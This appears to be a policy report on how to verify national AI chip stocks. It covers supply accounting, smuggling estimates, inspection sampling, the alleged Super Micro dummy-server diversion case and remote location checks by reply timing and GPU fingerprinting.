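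Mistakes in this kind of bookkeeping can be large. Until April 2026, Epoch AI counted some chips twice because it did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those it assigned to "other" owners. This error produced the extra 1 million H100-equivalents in the changelog, which is twice what the invented party declares.

Even with a flawless list of owners, an inspector would not know which building to visit, and Epoch AI had placed only 15 per cent of the stock in known facilities. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI also attributes rented chips to the company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic are counted as owning very little of the compute they use.

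In October 2026, Epoch AI added an estimate by country, based on customs records and domestic production. It estimated that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. A verifier needs a national total for *T*, though the total doesn't show where in the country the chips are.

Customs records can also miss chips, because many cross borders inside other goods. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that around $50 billion of US net chip imports are "hidden" in trade data this way. The estimate covers all kinds of semiconductors, but AI chips commonly travel inside servers, so a verifier has to work out what was in each server.

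### Resellers, home production and old stock

A chipmaker's sales records become much less useful once a chip is resold. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy Nvidia's chips directly from the company, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through distributors. The few major distributors usually sell through small resellers scattered around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip and propose tracing a random sample instead. Because documents can be forged, they expect this to work mainly against less sophisticated smugglers.

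Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, unaccounted for. The reports do not prove that these chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

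Domestic production is harder to estimate than imports because there is no foreign seller whose accounts a verifier can examine. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, and for Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, it relies on the company's annual report. A state that wanted to hide chips could tell its own manufacturers to understate their output. *T* is therefore likely to be least certain for a country that makes its own chips, which would be a serious problem under a treaty between the United States and China. A partial remedy is to track chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten suggest doing if smaller covert factories become feasible.

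Old chips cause both undercounts and overcounts. Epoch AI's Nvidia data begins in 2022, so it leaves out chips sold earlier, and it does not explicitly subtract chips that owners have retired. This matters little for the world total, because recent sales are so much larger than old ones, but it could matter for a party that bought early. If an operator scraps an old chip without recording it, the chip stays in the expected stock, and an honest party looks as though it is hiding chips.

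### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Estimates of smuggling are attempts to measure a real gap of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Epoch AI estimated the trade from both the supply side and the demand side.

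Epoch AI's supply-side estimate started with publicly alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment affects the result most. If all the alleged cases were genuine and made up 80 per cent of the total, the total would be about 350,000, but if they made up 10 per cent, it would be 2.8 million. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25 per cent, based on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at 530,000 after both adjustments.

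The comparison with fraud is reasonable, since catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments, but nobody has tested it for chips. Megaspeed and an alleged scheme involving Supermicro servers make up 89 per cent of the list, and courts had not ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which brought the estimate to 700,000 chips.

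This approach comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate of annual smuggling to cover 2025.

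| Estimate | Period covered | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | 2024–2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | 2024–2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

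The estimates agree fairly well, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. Epoch AI's combined interval also looks too narrow. Epoch AI averaged the results of its two models, which made the combined interval narrower than either model's own. Averaging reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the models' errors are independent, and these models probably share some errors because they draw on some of the same cases.

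Trade data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Part of it could have an innocent explanation, since importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. Servers made in Malaysia and resold through a third country could then appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports but does not yet require it.

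Smuggling adds few chips to the world total, because the chipmaker has normally already recorded the sale. It mostly causes chips to be counted under the wrong owner or country. The 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to Chinese buyers exclude smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's interval for smuggling raises China's total to between about 1.4 million and 2.7 million. A verifier could therefore know the world total exactly and still be wrong about one country's total by a factor of nearly two.

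### A gap of 60,000 chips

For the invented party, suppose that a verifier with access to sellers' records can replace the 625,000 assumed earlier with a better estimate. The party makes no chips and held none at the start. Sellers delivered 590,000 H100s to it, and documents show that it has retired or re-exported 30,000 of them:

expected stock = 590,000 − 30,000 = 560,000

gap = 560,000 − 500,000 = 60,000

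Declared coverage is 500,000 ÷ 560,000, or 89 per cent.

Both inputs are uncertain. Suppose that the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is 24,000 for deliveries and 7,000 for removals. If the two errors are independent, they combine as follows:

standard error of the gap = √(24,000² + 7,000²) = 25,000

The gap of 60,000 chips is therefore 2.4 times its standard error of 25,000. Its 95 per cent interval is 60,000 ± 1.96 × 25,000, or about 11,000 to 109,000 chips. If the declaration were complete and the errors followed a normal distribution, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred. The probability that the party is honest is a separate figure, because it also depends on evidence from outside the accounts. Even the bottom of the interval, 11,000 chips, counts as large-scale compute under Baker and colleagues' definition.

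The result depends heavily on having the sellers' records. If the verifier had only public data, and the 90 per cent interval for deliveries spanned a factor of two, the standard error would be about 120,000. The same gap would then be half a standard error, too small to count as evidence.

The interval also allows only for random errors. If the verifier has misunderstood what the party was counting, or on what date, the whole interval is shifted. The verifier should therefore test innocent explanations before suspecting diversion. Avellar and Grunewald recommend several of the records in the table for checking exports.

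| Innocent explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| The chips are in transit or at a server builder | Carrier tracking data, air waybills and the builder's delivery notes |
| The chips have arrived but are still in storage | Warehouse receiving reports and inventory logs |
| The declaration and the estimate refer to different dates | Dated delivery records for the weeks between them |
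| The operator scrapped chips or returned faulty ones without reporting it | Recyclers' certificates and the manufacturer's warranty returns, by serial number |
| The party re-exported more chips than the documents show | Customs entries in the receiving country |
| The estimate includes both a distributor's purchase and its resale | Serial numbers on both invoices |
| The two sides count different things, such as silicon pieces and packages | Model numbers on invoices, read against the agreement's definitions |
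| The party owns the chips but keeps them in another country | Hosting contracts and the other country's declaration |

A difference in dates could easily explain the whole gap. If the party's stock were growing as fast as world sales, it would rise from 500,000 to 560,000 in about six weeks, so a declaration that was accurate on 1 October would be 60,000 short by the middle of November. Chips in storage are another plausible explanation. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a company about the same size as the invented party, had about 23,000 GPUs waiting to be installed at the end of 2025.

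These explanations affect the accounts differently. If certificates show that the operator scrapped another 20,000 chips, the expected stock falls to 540,000 and the declaration may still be complete. If the verifier instead finds 20,000 chips in a warehouse, the expected stock stays at 560,000 and the operator should have declared them, though it may have omitted them through carelessness. In both cases, 40,000 chips remain unexplained. If the standard error is unchanged, this gap is 1.6 standard errors and its 95 per cent interval now includes zero.

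Serial numbers provide the strongest test, because without them a certificate for 20,000 "GPUs" could refer to chips the verifier has already subtracted. A party with nothing to hide can usually produce some of these records within weeks. If it doesn't, the gap remains unexplained, and the verifier has to look for buildings that might hold the missing chips.

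## Inspecting declared data centres

Supply accounting does not check the party's 500,000 declared chips, so someone has to visit the 20 sites to confirm that the chips are there. An inspector needs permission or a legal right to enter, and a detailed list to compare with what is in the building.

### The inventory and the rack map

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for export-control inspections, and most of it would also suit a treaty. Before the visit, the company sends the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map showing where the equipment is, and shipping and receiving logs. It also sends the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors.

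BIS's shipment records can help inspectors by giving them a rough idea of how many chips to expect, though they cannot replace a current inventory. If a company has bought a very large number of chips and the inspector finds a building that could not house them, a violation is likely.

The operator has to finalise the inventory at a stated time, before anyone chooses which chips to check. Otherwise, it could change the list to suit the check. Ordinary repairs after that time will cause some mismatches. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 A100s and H100s a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, Site 7 would replace about 112 chips a year, and a month-old list would include about nine that had since been replaced. A random sample of 300 chips would have roughly a one in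 ten chance of including at least one of those nine. A single missing serial number is therefore weak evidence of diversion, but it is a reason to ask for the repair log.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to read all 25,000 serial numbers at Site 7. Nuclear inspectors have long used a formula for the size of a random sample:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here *n* is the number of chips to check, *N* is the number on the list, *d* is the number of missing chips the inspectors want to be able to detect, and *β* is the acceptable probability of detecting none of them.

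If inspectors pick *n* chips at random, each missing chip has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that the sample includes none of the *d* missing chips is then about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

Suppose that 250 of the 25,000 chips at Site 7 are missing, and that the inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, so *β* is 0.05:

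n = 25,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/250)) ≈ 298

If 5,000 chips are missing from the party's whole declaration of 500,000:

n = 500,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/5,000)) ≈ 300

The second list is 20 times as long but needs only two more checks, because the missing share is 1 per cent in both cases. Each random pick has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is present, whatever the length of the list. The chance that every pick does so is about 0.99^n, which falls to 5 per cent at around 298 picks. The sample size depends far more on how small a loss the inspectors want to detect:

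| Chips missing from Site 7 | Share of the site | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 15 |
| 250 | 1% | 298 |
| 25 | 0.1% | 2,824 |
| 1 | 0.004% | 23,750 |

A sample of 300 across the whole declaration would put only about 15 checks at each site. The full sample is enough to detect 5,000 missing chips, even if all of them came from Site 7, but inspectors would probably miss a loss of 250 there. To detect a 1 per cent loss at each site separately, they would need 20 × 298, or 5,960 checks.

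The party-wide sample also requires inspectors to visit all 20 sites. If they visit only eight, chosen at random, and the 5,000 missing chips all came from one site, they have a 40 per cent chance of visiting that site. Checking more chips at the eight sites would not raise that chance.

If 250 or more chips had been missing, the inspectors would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of noticing in 298 checks. Finding nothing wrong does not mean that the site is 95 per cent likely to be complete.

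The sample should be spread over as many servers as possible, because chips probably go missing a server at a time. At Site 7, 250 missing chips would fill about 31 of the 3,125 servers. An inspector who tried to save time by picking only 38 servers from the rack map and reading all eight chips in each would check 304 chips, but would have only about a 32 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing servers. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 288 servers.

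The result does not hold if the operator can influence the sample. If the operator closes 2 per cent of the racks for "maintenance", all 250 gaps could be in those racks, and inspectors would have no chance of finding one. Advance notice of the sample is almost as bad. An operator who knew the 298 serial numbers the day before would need to bring back only the missing chips among them, probably two or three. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample themselves after they arrive, reveal each choice just before they check it, and treat any chip they cannot see as missing until the operator produces it.

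The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognises a missing chip. If a replica in the missing chip's place fools the inspector half the time, the sample has to double to about 600. If a replica with the right sticker fools the inspector every time, even checking all 25,000 chips would not reveal that any are missing.

### The Super Micro indictment

US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replicas in this way in Southeast Asia in 2025. In March 2026 they charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The main public account is the Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which stresses that everything it takes from the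 indictment is an allegation.

According to the release, a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics company then repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

The manufacturer's compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025. To deceive the auditors, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers, where the real ones should have been. Some of the dummies allegedly reappeared at a warehouse before a Commerce Department inspection. The Department of Justice alleges that Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on the dummies and their boxes. The warehouse's surveillance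 cameras recorded them doing this.

One defendant also impersonated an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the indictment, though the press release does not mention this. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the Commerce Department's check to December 2025. It adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The Californian broadcaster KEYT reports that Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was off-site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

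Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Straits Times, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial was set for 2 November (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*), but no verdict appears to have been publicly reported as of early December. Chang had not appeared in court as of October (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but the charges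 against the other two men remain allegations.

If the account is right, the auditors could have discovered that the warehouse was full of dummies by opening and testing the first server, and a bigger sample would not have helped. The table lists the checks that would probably have exposed each alleged deception.

| Alleged deception | Check |
|---|---|
| Non-working replicas | Choose servers at random, open them and run a test on each |
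| Transferred serial-number stickers | Compare the sticker with the number stored electronically in the hardware, and look for damaged adhesive |
| A defendant posing as a law firm's assistant | Compare everyone present with the credentials sent in advance |
| An auditor who stayed away and received photos and videos | Have someone other than the buyer or seller choose the auditor, and require dated photographs with location data |
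| False leases for data-centre space | Visit the leased space and check its power and cooling |

### Testing the machines and the building

Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening equipment by the serial numbers on its stickers, then confirming them with attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity. The inspector sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware, and then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica doesn't have the key, but if it is connected to a network, it could forward the number to the real chip in another country and return the signed answer. Inspectors should therefore disconnect the server from outside networks first.

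Inspectors can also run a calculation on the server that takes a known time on eight H100s and measure the server's power use, which should approach 8 kilowatts at roughly one kilowatt per chip. A live test is harder when the servers are supposedly in storage, as at the alleged warehouse. A few randomly chosen boxes would then have to go to a test bench with enough power and cooling.

The inspectors next compare the building with its plans. Nuclear inspectors do this to check that a plant has no undeclared equipment or hidden routes for material. In a data centre, they would walk every room, count the racks, and check the electrical supply and cooling. Site 7 needs about 25 megawatts to run the chips on its list. A 10-megawatt supply would be too small, while a 60-megawatt supply might support more than twice as many chips. Spare capacity is common at sites that plan to expand, so it justifies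 a more thorough search but does not show that the site has undeclared chips. Tracing the fibre cables that leave the building would also help show whether the site can join other sites in a single training run.

Inspectors finish by recording what they found. Avellar and Grunewald recommend photographs with times and locations, screenshots of the matching inventory records, and a report that lists every discrepancy and the operator's explanation for it. The next inspectors can then ask about the same racks.

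### Cameras and seals between visits

Inspectors see a site only on the day they visit, and the operator could start moving chips out after they leave. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that inspectors count the chips and then install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave the site.

Inspectors have used such cameras before. The IAEA houses its own in containers that reveal tampering, and in Iraq a UN commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing every camera within view of another, which would record any attempt to cover or move it. Each camera should also hold a cryptographic certificate in its hardware so that the inspector can confirm which device the pictures come from. Adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement across a boundary around guarded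 items, would force a cheat to defeat a second system. Suitable cameras may be hard to buy, because the IAEA's purpose-built ones are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found an off-the-shelf model that seems suitable, but could not confirm that it embeds the time and location in its footage.

A seal is a simpler device, a numbered tag or wire that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a trace. Inspectors could put one on each rack or server they have checked, and on a later visit examine only the seals. Seals suit equipment that nobody touches, such as chips in storage, but staff in a working data centre would break some every week. Replacing chips alone would require opening about two servers a week at Site 7, and staff also open servers to replace fans, cables and power supplies. Each broken seal would need a log entry and perhaps camera footage of the repair. If the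 operator opens hundreds of sealed servers a year for good reasons, inspectors could easily overlook a few dishonest openings.

It may be more practical to seal the spare exits and point cameras at the remaining doors and loading bays. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms and is hard to carry out unnoticed, though someone could remove single chips and take them out in a bag. Any camera failure would weaken the check, and after a long enough outage the inspectors would have to draw a new sample.

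### Checking without a visit

Three cheaper methods would not require inspectors to visit every site. Avellar and Grunewald used their own judgement to rate how effective and intrusive each one is. Nobody yet uses return requests to verify export controls.

| Method | Main costs | Intrusiveness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Travel and skilled labour | High | High |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Installing and securing the cameras | Moderate, mostly during set-up | Medium |
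| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Staff time at both ends | Moderate | Medium |
| Random return request | A chip registry, trained staff and secure storage | Moderate | High |

Fixed cameras can watch continuously, but they show only what is in front of them. In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor directs them, for instance to open a particular server. Both methods are vulnerable to software that replaces live video with synthetic video. The auditor can make this harder by controlling the encrypted video link and making unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code supplied during the call.

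Holding up the code shows that the video is live but not that the servers work, and a live tour of a warehouse full of dummy servers could look convincing. A walkthrough would also have to include the attestation test. The location data in the video helps, but Avellar and Grunewald accept that a capable opponent could forge it. Walkthroughs are therefore better for following up a visit, when the auditor already knows what the rooms look like, than for replacing the first visit.

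In a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and order the owners to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine each chip, check its identity and send it back. They would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

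This is a strong test, because the owner has to produce the real chip. However, the deadline may be too long. A courier could fly a chip from southern China to Singapore in an afternoon, so a smuggler who kept track of where each chip was might meet it. The risk of being caught at customs and the work of removing chips from a distant cluster at short notice would still make smuggling harder.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add little to the replacements that data centres already make, but how much they add depends on the sample. For the invented party as a whole, 300 returns a year would add about 13 per cent to the 2,250 chips it would replace anyway. To detect a 1 per cent loss at Site 7 alone, BIS would have to recall 298 chips from a site that normally replaces 112, and a server may have to stop while one of its chips is away. Return requests therefore seem better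 for detecting large losses across many sites than small losses at one site.

### How many inspections are feasible

The time needed for an inspection depends mostly on how long each check takes. If two inspectors need 15 minutes to find a server, open it, test it and record the result, one pair would need about 75 hours for 298 checks. Four pairs would need between two and three days. Repeating this at all 20 sites would take one pair about 1,500 hours, not counting travel. The invented party's chips equal only about 2.5 per cent of Epoch AI's older estimate of the world's stock.

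BIS would struggle with such a workload. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not be enough. The money would also have to pay for licensing and for enforcing controls on many goods besides chips. They therefore recommend reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports and cases where a cheaper check, such as timing a chip's replies to a distant server, finds something odd.

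They also propose that BIS accredit private auditors, although no such system exists yet. This could provide many more inspectors than BIS could hire. But the allegations about the "friendly" auditor suggest that accreditation would not be enough if the inspected company could choose its auditor. BIS could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and repeat a small share of their inspections itself.

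### Protecting trade and military secrets

Operators and governments have serious objections to inspections. An inspector who walks through a data centre may learn how the operator cools and connects its chips, who its customers are and how much capacity it keeps in reserve. At a military site, even the number of racks may be secret, and a state may suspect that the other side's inspectors are choosing targets or planting listening devices.

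The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through *managed access*, under which the host may cover sensitive equipment, switch off screens and let inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random. Inspectors of AI chips could accept similar limits, because they need serial numbers and test results but not models, data or customers' names. They could use instruments that both sides have examined and leave them in the building. Cameras could cover the exits but not the racks.

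The inventory can stay mostly secret. The party could give the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list, which fixes the contents without revealing them, and later disclose only the entries the inspectors pick. The inspectors would still have to know the total number of entries to draw a fair sample. If a site is closed to foreigners, staff could bring the selected chips to a room outside the fence, much as in a return request but with a deadline of about an hour. Scher and Thiergart note that checking location remotely, through the chips, would avoid physical access and might reveal only a general location.

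Each of these limits reduces what an inspection can establish. If the host brings chips to the fence, inspectors can check whether it has them nearby, but they learn nothing about the building. Covering a rack is harmless only if inspectors can still choose it for the sample. If the host may exclude 1 per cent of the racks for secrecy, every chip in those racks could be missing, 250 at a site like Site 7, and the sample could not detect it.

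## Checking a chip's location from a distance

*Delay-based location verification* puts an upper limit on a chip's distance from a server at a known place by timing the chip's authenticated reply. Someone could repeat the check every day without visiting the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and not invasive, but class it as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify export controls.

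GPS can't reliably show where a chip is, because its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

### Timing a reply

The check has four steps:

1. A *landmark*, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back.
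3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The signature is the same attestation an inspector could request at the rack. The number is new each time, so nobody can record an answer in advance.

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 going each way:

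distance ≤ 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Radio links can carry signals at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the distance limit is 1,500 km, whatever equipment the operator uses.

| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light in fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 45 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
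| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, because it only adds delay. A chip 100 km away could reply over fibre in 1 millisecond. If busy routers stretch this to 10 milliseconds, the maximum distance calculated from fibre speed grows from 100 km to 1,000 km, and the chip is still within it. A chip 3,000 km away could not reply that quickly, because a signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to get there and back, even in a vacuum. To reduce the effect of congestion, the verifier can send many challenges and use the fastest reply, which had the least delay.

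An operator can also slow the replies on purpose. This hides where the chip is but cannot produce a false confirmation, so the verifier should treat a slow reply as inconclusive, not as proof that the chip has left.

It is safer to subtract only the part of the chip's own working time that nobody could avoid. Suppose that signing normally takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds. Subtracting all 4 would cut the vacuum limit from 1,500 km to 900 km. But if a cheat found a way to sign in 1 millisecond, the chip could be up to 1,350 km away.

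The closer a landmark is to the place being ruled out, the faster the chip must reply. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from the main island of Hainan in southern China, and light needs about 13 milliseconds for the round trip. If a chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, answers a Singapore landmark in 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 km and cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive in under 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so with several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

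Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one building from another. If the operator of Site 7 moved 5,000 chips across town and reconnected them, the chips would probably still pass the check.

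### Who is answering

A timed reply shows how far away the holder of the key is. It can therefore expose a replica that forwards the random number to the real chip in another country. Forwarding the number from Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would delay the reply by at least 17 milliseconds. But if someone copied the chip's key to an ordinary computer near the landmark, that computer could reply promptly and correctly while the chip ran elsewhere.

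Copying a chip's keys may be possible. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the features protecting its keys to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. A smuggler or a state would have that access for years. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, treat tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

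Each chip has its own key, though, so someone moving 5,000 chips would have to extract 5,000 keys. If each extraction takes laboratory work, the method should still be a serious obstacle to brokers who resell servers for profit. A flaw that exposed keys through software would be much worse, because a cheat could exploit it on every chip at once.

Avellar and Grunewald describe two other weaknesses. Anyone who gains control of a landmark can falsify its measurements, and an operator with unusually fast network links can make a chip seem nearer than it is. The physical limit already allows for fast links, so the second method works only if the verifier has assumed ordinary internet speeds to get a tighter estimate. For example, a verifier might treat 10 milliseconds as 500 km because internet traffic usually takes indirect routes. A chip 1,000 km away on a direct private fibre could then appear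 to be only 500 km away.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion and keeping a central registry that ties each chip to a location. Nearby landmarks can usefully limit how far away a chip could be, without any assumption about normal traffic.

### Tests on real hardware

There is little public evidence of how well these checks perform. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia H100s, in which servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines, acted as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives the number of landmarks or the error in the locations. The demonstration is evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but it doesn't establish how often a working system would put a chip in the wrong country or how well it would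 resist an owner who tried to cheat.

Nvidia has since built its own version. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* relays a Reuters report that the software combines attestation with network delays to estimate which country a chip is in, starting with the Blackwell generation. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes its accuracy as similar to that of IP geolocation, which estimates a location from an internet address. That method usually gets the country right but is much less reliable for cities. This claim also comes without error figures or landmark counts. A more informative test would put chips at known distances from a stated number of landmarks and let an independent team try to make them seem closer.

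Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that employs Grunewald, estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year altogether. The upper figure would buy about 420 H100 chips at $30,000 each. Developing the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, would cost less than $1 million. Renting landmarks from a cloud company, as in the demonstration, could be cheaper, but the verifier would then depend on that company for the landmarks' location and security.

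### Fingerprinting a GPU

Tee and Happel propose a way to identify chips without a stored key. Their program makes a GPU's many processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they do so. The order differs between GPUs of the same model because manufacturing leaves small physical differences between them.

A single recorded order would be easy to copy and send again. The program therefore starts from a *seed*, a number that determines which threads race and how long each waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the verifier would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark would send the chip an unused seed from that record, time the response and check that the fingerprint matches.

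To test this, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. Using a single run, they identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they were right every time (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 per cent). In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, the seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

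These are good results for a first attempt, but an error rate that is small among 24 chips would produce many false alarms among hundreds of thousands. If single runs misidentified 1.2 per cent of 350,000 chips, each round of checks would produce 4,200 false alarms. Larger numbers of chips are also harder to tell apart, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet shown whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, changes in temperature and years of use, or whether someone could cheat by simulating the chip.

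Timing is a further difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a very long time compared with the journey of the signal. If the running time varies by 1 per cent, or a cheat makes the program 1 per cent faster, the difference is 29 milliseconds. In fibre, this corresponds to:

200 × 29 ÷ 2 = 2,900 km

The verifier would have to know the fastest possible running time to within about 0.3 per cent to keep this error below 1,000 km. Tee and Happel recognise that irregular running times and faster hardware settings could hide the fact that a chip has moved. At present, their fingerprint is better evidence of a chip's identity than of its location. An inspector on site does not need to time the answer, so the method might be useful sooner for exposing replicas with copied keys during inspections.

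### Chips that do not answer

Even a perfectly accurate check provides no information about a chip that doesn't reply. The chip may be switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship. It may be on a military network with no outside connection, or too old to sign a challenge, or made by a company that runs no landmarks. Or the owner may never have enrolled it.

Suppose that the invented party's H100s can take part in a delay-based scheme, and that 350,000 of the declared 500,000 reply fast enough to confirm the country they are in. Supply accounting put the expected stock at 560,000:

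remotely monitored coverage = 350,000 ÷ 560,000 = 62.5%

Dividing by the declared 500,000 would give a higher figure of 70 per cent, but would ignore the 60,000 chips missing from the declaration. The 95 per cent interval for the expected stock is about 511,000 to 609,000, so coverage could be between 57 and 68 per cent. This uncertainty comes entirely from the supply estimate, so it would remain even if every location were right.

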